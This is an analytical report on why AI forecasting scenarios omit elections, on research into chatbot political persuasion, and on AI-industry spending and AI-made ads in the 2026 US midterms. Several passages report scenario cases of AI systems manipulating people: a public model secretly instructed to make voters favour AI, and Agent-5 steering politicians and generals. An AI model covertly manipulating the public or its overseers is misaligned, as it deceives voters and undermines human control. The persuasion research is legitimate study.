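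Leaving out electoral politics affects the plot of the AI Futures Project's story of rival companies. A treaty takes effect at the start of 2028 and shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, which throws the economy into disarray. Some people discuss leaving the treaty, but the AIs advise every country to stay in. No American opposition candidate promises to turn the data centres back on, though that would be the obvious promise to make. By the end of the year, an AI that enforces the treaty runs on most of the world's AI chips, so a president who took office in January 2029 would find it very hard to withdraw. The committee that makes decisions about AI gives limited votes to Japan, Germany, Israel and other close allies, but the story never mentions a seat for the opposition party.

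Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, an essay from June 2024, doesn't include an election campaign either. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AGI by about 2027 and some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought Congress would probably have to be involved, to fund the trillions of dollars the project would cost and to provide checks and balances. But he expected the national security establishment to drive the project, stepping in once it understood what superintelligence would mean for military power.

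The table includes the two AI Futures Project scenarios that have a campaign, for comparison.

| Scenario | Who decides about AI | Is there an election? | What the election changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laine | Companies, then a small national elite | 2028 and 2032, with parties and platforms | In 2028, how fast AI spreads through offices; in 2032, who owns robots |
| New Consensus | Companies before the crash | Yes, with a campaign | Puts an outsider in office |
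| AI 2040: Plan A | The new president | 2028, with rival plans | Whether the US seeks a deal with China |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Oversight Committee | 2028, with a campaign | Very little |
| Citrini Research | Companies and investors | No, the memo is from June 2028 | Nothing |
| AI Futures Project, rival companies | The President, a committee and three AIs | No | Nothing |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau" | Developers, then governments | New president in one ending | The tone of speeches |
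| "Big AI" | Five companies and the President | No | Nothing |
| "Diplomacy" | American and Chinese leaders | New presidents in both endings | One loosens a ban |
| "Arms race" | American and Chinese leaders | No | Nothing |
| "Take-off" | Two companies, then their AIs | Emergency elections in one ending | Nothing |
| Aschenbrenner | The national security establishment | No | Nothing |
| Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario | Technology companies | The story ends in 2026 | Nothing |

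### Why writers leave the election out

Some writers may have concluded that the vote won't matter. Aschenbrenner comes closest to arguing this. If any president would respond to superintelligence by starting a government project, the choice of candidate matters little and a writer can skip the campaign. This political claim could be wrong, because the two parties might agree on beating China but disagree about who runs the project, and that person would be extremely powerful.

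Other stories, such as Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), end before the 2028 election. Kokotajlo's story covers the 2024 election and says a lot about how AI might shape opinion, including propaganda that learns from its audience's reactions and patchy rules that might cover advertisers but not political campaigns. But the story doesn't depend on who wins. The successes that *AI 2027* credits it with are mostly technical, such as models that reason step by step in text. The exception is export controls on AI chips, which the government imposed without an election being fought over them.

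The story of rival companies has a similar problem with time, since it gives each month or two of 2027 its own chapter but covers 2028 in a few paragraphs, after the main decisions have been made. Its author also admits choosing a branch in which the treaty holds, largely because that was easier to model than a world war. An election also makes a story harder to write, because each possible winner needs a separate branch. The Centre for Future Generations already had ten endings, and adding a second possible president to each would have made twenty.

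Reluctance to write about real politicians is probably another reason. Most of these stories have invented companies and an unnamed president. American charities may not support or oppose candidates, so nonprofits have reason to be careful, although they can still invent a campaign. One reader of the rival-companies scenario suggested naming the real AI companies, because Google and Anthropic would behave differently if they were in the lead. Real presidents would also behave differently from one another. A president without a party has no donors to please and no record to defend, so the writer can have him do whatever the plot needs. Laine's story is more useful because it is specific enough to be proved wrong more easily.

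The parties have also given scenario writers little material. Jonathan White, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, argues that political leaders manage crises and appeal to nostalgia instead of offering long-term visions. According to LSE's *The end of the future* (2026), which summarises his argument, this leaves technology companies to fill the gap. A scenario writer who wants a party's plan for superintelligence would have to make one up, as the AI 2040 team did.

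The scenarios differ on how much voters will care about AI. In *AI 2040*, AI is the biggest issue of 2028. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), it starts to become one of the top four social issues for many people between 2028 and 2030. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, anti-AI feeling rises sharply, but almost nobody outside the technology industry has AI at the top of their mind.

It is hard to know which explanation applies to a particular story. In the European scenarios, the president inaugurated in July 2031 suggests that the American calendar wasn't a priority, which would be understandable in a study written largely for European policymakers. In any case, five scenarios without a campaign are weaker evidence than they look, because the Centre for Future Generations exchanged ideas informally with other scenario projects, including AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland both commented on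 its drafts.

### Who gets a seat in a tabletop exercise

Some scenarios draw on tabletop exercises, so the roles chosen for them can affect what the scenarios leave out. In a comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, Kokotajlo said that its months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic. But he added that such things happen quite often in the exercises his team runs, "so I do actually take it seriously".

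Roughly a dozen people play the AI Futures Project's exercise over an afternoon. The most important roles are the US government, China, the leading American AI company and the AIs themselves. Play usually begins shortly before takeoff and covers a year or two. An organiser can ask someone to speak for Congress or the public, but one person reacting to events is a poor substitute for an electorate that can vote the president out on a fixed date.

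In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, teams play governments and AI companies. Its facilitators reported in 2024 that, in 43 games run over four years, races between teams were destabilising and international agreements often emerged but proved fragile. The game simulates a longer period than the AI Futures Project's, long enough that a real American government would face several elections, but no team plays an opposition party trying to win the presidency.

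RAND, an American research institute, uses a narrower design. In its "Day After" exercises on AGI, participants play senior National Security Council officials who must advise the president during a crisis that lasts days, such as a wave of cyberattacks from an unknown source. The exercises leave out voters, which is reasonable because no election could affect a decision that officials must make by the evening. But players probably don't think about the upcoming election, as real officials would in October 2028.

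These designs make some outcomes too easy to reach. A player in the president's seat can sign a treaty with China in ten minutes, without finding 67 senators to approve it or worrying that a rival will campaign against it. The president can also merge companies or shut down data centres without any loss of popularity affecting the game. Because the players know the game is about AI, they give AI far more attention than a real White House that also had to deal with inflation and a war. If treaties come up often in exercises, this could be partly because no player can punish a president for signing one.

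The bias could also go the other way. Voters who fear AI might push a real president towards a treaty that a hawkish player would refuse. Without a player who represents voters, the game can't show which effect is stronger, and repeating it dozens of times with the same roles won't help.

An organiser could test this fairly easily. One player would lead the opposition and could make promises, demand documents and attack the president's decisions. In the turn covering November 2028, people outside the game would vote after reading only what the players had made public, and the winner would take over the American seat two turns later. Running the same exercise with and without the vote would show whether presidents make different choices when they can lose an election.

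## Experiments on AI persuasion and campaign advice

In *AI 2027*, both major parties get campaign help from a superhuman AI in 2028. Millions of voters also talk to a smaller model secretly instructed to make them feel better about AI. The scenario assumes that an AI can change voters' minds in conversation and give campaigns better advice than people do. Researchers have tested the first assumption much more thoroughly than the second.

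### The two studies of December 2025

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments, run before three national elections, in which people chatted with an AI that argued for one of the candidates. The American experiment included 2,306 citizens and took place about two months before the 2024 election. Participants placed themselves on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, talked for about six minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of them, and then rated the candidates again. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher.

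The shifts were small in the United States. Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters and 1.51 points towards Trump among likely Harris voters. The larger shift is about four times the effect of ordinary advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports almost four points towards Trump and 2.3 towards Harris, so it is unclear from press accounts which side's chatbot was more persuasive.

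The same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. One likely reason for the smaller shift in the United States is that Americans had had years to make up their minds about Trump. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift came among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelics. Few voters are likely to have had firm views on that question.

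About a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined why chatbots persuade. Its three experiments had a combined sample of 76,977 British adults. The conversations covered 707 political issues, used 19 models and lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person, then compared people's opinions with those of a control group.

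A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points. Using personal information about the participant added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to American readers. These results weaken the case for Forethought's coup scenario, in which a ruling party wins landslides with precisely targeted messages.

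Argyle and her co-authors did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but in the British study a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. If the British result is right, studies of campaign advertisements, including the AI-made ones of 2026, will underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Fact-checkers, mostly automated, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions were usually the least accurate. For example, one version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time otherwise. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, thinks that a chatbot that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones. Lying itself didn't seem to help, because a model told to fabricate information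 was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

### Newer models and human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models with expert human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters could choose the issues, prepare for three weeks and win bonuses of up to £1,000.

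The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. The team estimated that none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the average AI. But the AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. It normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

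The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. A campaign that persuaded voters during the primaries would therefore have to persuade most of them again in the autumn.

Changing opinions and getting people to act seem to require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people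 who had disagreed with the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already agreed.

Lin and his co-authors saw something similar in 2024. Participants who talked to a chatbot that favoured their own candidate rated themselves 2–3 points more likely to vote. The effect was larger among those who weren't already certain to vote, but the median participant was already certain. The ratings also reflect only what participants said they would do, and people who say they will vote don't always do so.

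Field experiments on turnout are more realistic. Northeastern Global News (2026) described one in which Katherine Haenschen and her colleagues sent ordinary text messages, without AI, to randomly chosen people and checked who voted. The effects were modest, and messages that only encouraged early voting led people to vote sooner without increasing turnout.

Several campaigns had AI text voters in the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) interviewed Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, who used the chatbots despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI". In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, AI texting reached more than a million voters and led to more than 10,000 conversations, according to Deseret News (2026). That is about one conversation for every hundred people texted. These figures indicate how many people will talk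 to a campaign's chatbot, but without a comparison group they can't show how many changed their votes.

### From attitude points to votes

A four-point shift on a 100-point scale changes a person's vote only if they were already near the middle, so it doesn't mean that four voters in a hundred change sides. Someone who moves from 95 to 91 on a scale where 100 means Trump will still vote for Trump. The British studies are even weaker evidence about votes, because they measured opinions about policies, and people often vote for a candidate whose policies they dislike.

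Lin and his colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Support for Harris was 3.06 points higher among Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and support for Trump was 2.22 points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. The margin between the candidates therefore differed by about 5.3 points between the two groups, or about 2.6 points per chatbot if both contributed equally. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had planned.

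To get from there to an election result, multiply three numbers:

change in margin = effect of one conversation on the margin × share of voters who have one × share of the effect left on election day

In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia, a state with about five million voters, by 11,779 votes. If a campaign texted every voter in a state that size a month before the election and 1% had a real conversation, as in Wisconsin, that would be 50,000 people. An effect of 2.6 points on the margin would be worth 1,300 votes, or about 430 if a third of the effect lasted until the election.

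The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The 10% figure is the top of the range of reply rates that a partner in an AI texting firm gave in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Many of those replies are probably much shorter than the six-minute chats in the experiment.

| Case | Effect on the margin per conversation | Share of voters who have one | Share of effect left | Change in margin | Votes out of five million |
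|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's rate, a month before | 2.6 points | 1% | One third | 0.009 points | 430 |
| Firm's highest reply rate, a month before | 2.6 points | 10% | One third | 0.09 points | 4,300 |
| The same, on the final weekend | 2.6 points | 10% | All | 0.26 points | 13,000 |
| Canadian effect, a month before | 9.1 points | 10% | One third | 0.3 points | 15,000 |
| Half of all voters, a month before | 2.6 points | 50% | One third | 0.43 points | 22,000 |

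Three of the five cases would have been enough to change the result in Georgia in 2020, though they would make no difference in most states. The cases overstate the likely effect because the researchers paid people for their attention and the cases leave out the opponent's chatbots. However, newer models may be more persuasive than the 2024 models used in Lin's American experiment.

The share of voters reached is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and the same problem affects studies that work backwards from results. *Blameocracy* (2025), a paper on how politicians use blame, calculates a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people persuaded to act among those who received a message and wouldn't have acted without it. The rate is 0.94% if everyone in an average county could have encountered the rhetoric and about 9.45% if only a tenth could.

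### AI as a campaign adviser

An AI adviser helps a campaign decide what to say, to whom, and sometimes what to promise, but doesn't talk to voters itself. A superhuman adviser might be valuable even if voters refused to talk to AI, because its advice would improve the campaign's speeches and advertisements.

One part of the *Science* study resembles automated message testing. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies each time. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models but only about 0.6 to models their developers had already trained heavily. Such testing would probably give a campaign a modest gain.

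The debater experiments are a better test of advice to a human speaker. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. The AI had won by writing quickly and at length, which a candidate can't copy in a speech. In a televised debate, the advice would have to help in some other way, such as by improving the candidate's choice of subject.

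Campaigns can also use AI to simulate voters. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) described simulated focus groups of hundreds or thousands of invented people of different ages, religions and regions. Such groups are useful only if they answer as real voters would, and most earlier tests of this were too easy. In a 2023 test, a language model matched 90% of real survey respondents' vote choices, but the elections had already happened, and its training data could have included the results.

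The 2026 Senate races were a fairer test of simulated voters. Five weeks before election day, the survey company Verasight created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 states and asked a version of GPT-6 how each would vote. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the simulations' typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls taken at the same time. The simulations picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10. Both overestimated the Republicans, the simulations by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8.

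Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample. The simulations did surprisingly well without any interviews. But their errors were largest among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, the voters a campaign most needs to understand because committed partisans are easy to predict. The simulations also understated the differences between groups, so a campaign that relied on them might not notice that a message appealed strongly to one group and annoyed another.

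There is much less evidence about strategy. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, thought the most ambitious example so far was in Japan. Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, had an AI avatar answer 8,600 questions from the public over 17 days, and revised his manifesto after collating hundreds of comments. He finished fifth out of 56 candidates, and later won a seat in the upper house of parliament. The advisers in *AI 2027* do something similar when they work out which policies people want. But Anno was also a new and unusual candidate, so his result doesn't show how much the avatar helped.

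### Whether equal access cancels out

The formula for the margin suggests that two campaigns with equal access to the same AI cancel out each other's gains only if they reach the same number of voters. If one campaign's chatbot talks to 10% of voters and the other's to 5%, the first campaign keeps half of its gain, which would be about 2,150 votes in the second row of the table.

Money would affect how many people a campaign reaches, though less than on television, because a text conversation with an AI is cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might help small groups compete with richer rivals. A party's list of phone numbers, and whether people trust its messages enough to reply, might matter more than its budget. Phone companies and platforms could also block one side's messages.

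Parties with access to the same model may not get equally good help from it. The chatbots in Lin's experiments had the same instructions to be truthful, but those that supported candidates on the right made more false claims. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai wrote that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. The same model might argue less well for a party whose case depends on facts that are rare in its training data or on events after its training ended.

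Incumbency is a bigger problem because today's chatbots persuade mainly by listing facts, and an incumbent can create new facts, for example by signing a treaty. It is hard to tell from the experiments how a contest between the two sides' chatbots would go, since each participant heard an AI argue for only one side.

Finally, equal access to AI may give power to whoever supplies it. Hackenburg and his co-authors point out that even if all campaigns have the same access, AI companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In *AI 2027*, the supplier is the Oversight Committee, which includes the President.

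### A public model that promotes AI

The public model in *AI 2027* would have advantages over a campaign's chatbot. People already want to talk to it, so nobody has to persuade them to answer a text, and they talk to it repeatedly, so it can renew an effect that fades. It would also be trying to change opinions of AI, which are probably less fixed than opinions of presidential candidates. The large shift on the psychedelics question suggests that less fixed opinions are easier to change.

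Yet a model would have few chances to bring up politics in most conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said in October 2026 that they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, and that most of these were requests for facts, such as the date of an election. A model that praised AI in reply to unrelated questions would soon annoy people or make them suspicious.

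If half the public had one long conversation with the model about AI, and the effects matched those in the June 2026 study in size and persistence, average opinion of AI would be about one point higher on a 100-point scale a few months later. That is too small a change to save an unpopular Vice President's campaign. To matter, the model would need to have many such conversations with the same people, and the effects would have to add up. Hackenburg and his colleagues list whether repeated conversations have cumulative effects as a question for future research.

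The instructions might work without being secret. Participants in Lin's study knew what the AI was trying to do and their views still shifted, and labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. In the June 2026 study, how strongly people felt their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. But people would probably be angrier to learn that the government had given the instructions than that a machine wrote the words, so the committee would have good reason to keep the instructions secret.

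Most of the experiments tested open arguments, not hints in a conversation about something else. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, told Science News that a person might ask a chatbot about dinner and be told that the dish it suggests is Kamala Harris's favourite. Each hint would presumably have much less effect than a six-minute argument, but there could be thousands of them. A useful assistant might also improve people's opinion of AI without mentioning the subject, which would leave fact-checkers no claim to check.

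### What experiments on today's models cannot show

The newest models in the persuasion experiments, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are behind the GPT-6 that Verasight used and would be much further behind a superintelligence. A simple extrapolation of the 2025 study's results gives a gain of about 3.2 points for a model trained with 100 times more computing power. The study also found a 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that were similar in size but trained differently. A superintelligence would differ from current models in much more than size, so neither number is a good guide to how persuasive it would be.

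AI persuasion may not keep improving in the same way, because current AIs beat people mostly by writing more facts per minute, and a voter can read only so many. The AI in the June 2026 study already answered almost instantly, so a superintelligence could not gain much by being faster. It would need a different advantage, such as knowing which argument would change a particular person's mind. Personalisation has added very little so far, perhaps because current models are bad at it or because researchers gave them only a few facts about each person.

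The race ending of *AI 2027* is even harder to test this way, because Agent-5 influences politicians and generals who rely on it all day. The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers who had brief conversations with an unfamiliar partner, with little at stake. A closer test would give the same AI adviser for several months to executives or officials who had agreed to be misled about some of its aims, and check whether their decisions shifted towards those it favoured.

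## AI money and AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

The midterm election of 3 November 2026 involved a real electorate, unlike studies in which paid volunteers chat with a test bot. AI was an issue in the campaign, and campaigns also used it. Democrats won control of Congress and take over in January 2027. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

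### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The super PAC wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its network calls this a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS describes as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress twice rejected such limits on states in 2025, so the donors had reason to want a different Congress.

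Its main rival, Public First Action, is a nonprofit tied to several super PACs and wants binding rules for the leading AI companies. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026), and Gage puts the company's total at $40 million. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This condition probably makes less difference than it seems, since a nonprofit that receives $20 million for other work can put more of its other donations into campaigns.

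Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked candidates they considered too friendly to the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and veterans of Democratic campaigns lead Tomorrow Together. Meta had its own committees, one of which had spent about $1.3 million on Texas Republicans by late February, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

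Groups that want stronger safeguards spent more than the industry side. Gage, using a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer, counts $44.4 million from the former and $27.9 million from the latter. Another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, puts total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Both trackers' totals are about 2% of the $3.69 billion that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) found outside groups had spent on congressional races.

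The industry announced much larger sums. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April. By mid-October they had spent only $28.4 million on races and had a little over $20 million left, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges, and some probably went to advocacy and running costs. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter.

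### New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target.

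Bores was not the favourite in mid-January, when Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* gave betting-market odds of 47% for Micah Lasher, a former Nadler aide, and 31% for Bores. A reader pointed out that hardly anyone had bet, so the percentages meant little. Leading the Future had by then spent $118,350 against Bores, and it went on to spend more than $8 million.

Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Public First accounted for about $15 million of this, by Stan's figures. Sledge calculated that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries nationwide, of which $21.3 million, about 42%, went into this contest. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support of Lasher.

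Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores finished a close second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you". He then pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

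So $27 million had almost no effect on how the district's next representative will vote on AI. It isn't clear that the money had the intended effect on Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin is on Bores's side, but the super PAC's leaders didn't celebrate the result either. The $19 million in support may explain Bores's rise just as well as the backlash does, and nobody can separate the two effects.

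The donors may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about the Manhattan race. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, similarly told Rogelberg that the industry wanted legislators to know that anyone who led a push for regulation without its input would become a target. Public First wanted legislators who pushed for regulation to know they would have help.

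It is hard to tell whether the warning worked, because legislators who quietly drop a bill leave no record. Some legislators clearly were not intimidated. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to abandon an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state Senate seat the same week Bores lost.

### What the money won in November

The AI groups' records looked strong before the general election. By summer, according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, two hadn't yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

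Super PACs can achieve high success rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing causes. Spending small amounts in safe seats rewards friendly politicians and makes the group look powerful, which is useful if its influence in Congress depends on politicians fearing it.

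The AI groups did much the same in the autumn. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future entered three of these races and lost them all. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

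| Group | Aim | Primaries, by summer | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override the states | 25 won, 1 lost | Lost all 3 competitive races it chose, won safe seats and one Florida seat |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Lost only Bores | 4 Democrats won; 4 of 5 Republicans lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Elect Republicans friendly to AI | Not counted | All 3 Senate candidates lost |
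| Guardrails Alliance | Make AI industry money politically toxic | Not counted | All 5 targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | Not counted | All 6 targets lost |

The general-election results come from Gage, who names only the most prominent candidates. She warns that most of the successful attacks were on Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from them. Party explains nearly all of the results she reports. Of the 13 candidates she names as backed by the two big networks, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district the networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

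Two results are harder to explain by party. Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, and he also lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety laws and whom many of Leading the Future's donors dislike, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC that backed him in October. Neither result proves that the money decided the race, but Wiener's win shows that a legislator can specialize in AI regulation and still win an election.

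Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The groups still plan to return for the presidential election. Leading the Future says it is committed for several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Guardrails Alliance will keep trying to make the industry's money a liability for anyone who takes it.

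Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to adopt a new, more partisan plan, since it annoyed its Democratic donors by favouring Republicans. If they are right, the networks may stop funding both parties, and the industry's money in 2028 would go mainly to one nominee. There are already signs of this on the Republican side. Transformer reported after the midterms that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group, include executives from the venture capital firm of David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, and an apparent political consultant who oversees JD Vance's relations with donors.

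### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026), which cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter. That is over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, mostly because spending that year was so low, at an implied maximum of about $62,000. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with Republicans.

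The $187 million paid for showing the advertisements. AI saves money earlier, in production, where a campaign would otherwise hire actors and a film crew. The figure therefore reflects the advertisements' reach and does not include those savings.

Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) described uses of AI that ranged from replacing stock footage to creating deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. A fabricated speech could mislead viewers about a candidate in a way that a generated picture of a factory is unlikely to, especially if they never learn that the speech was fake.

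The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. The real share might be higher, because researchers can miss undisclosed AI videos. No general federal rule requires disclosure. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write a specific rule on AI in campaign advertising, which leaves the matter mostly to state laws and the platforms.

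Nobody has shown whether these advertisements won votes. Republicans made most of them and lost badly, but they might have lost by more without the ads. Comparing districts with and without AI advertisements would not isolate their effect, because campaigns advertise most where they expect a close result. A fair test would randomly assign viewers to see either an AI-made advertisement or a filmed version of the same script. The persuasion experiments suggest the difference would be small.

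The partisan split is relevant to the equal-access rule in AI 2027 because equal access can still lead to very unequal use. In 2026 both parties could buy the same video tools, but Republicans bought perhaps nine times as much exposure for the ads they made with them. Democrats may have held back because their voters dislike AI more, or because the party's message that year was hostile to AI.

### Ballot measures, hearings and bills

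Voters' clearest decisions on AI were local. Of 41 ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes examples from a Semafor report. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put constraints on large data-centre companies seeking tax breaks. Technology shares fell after the election because investors feared that the Democratic victory would slow construction. But a few dozen localities can't stop a national build-out, and a company they turn away can look for land elsewhere.

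The consequences in Congress so far are mostly promises. Shortly before the vote, Representative Greg Casar said Democrats would bring AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat three weeks after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself, which he described as "the existential crisis of our time".

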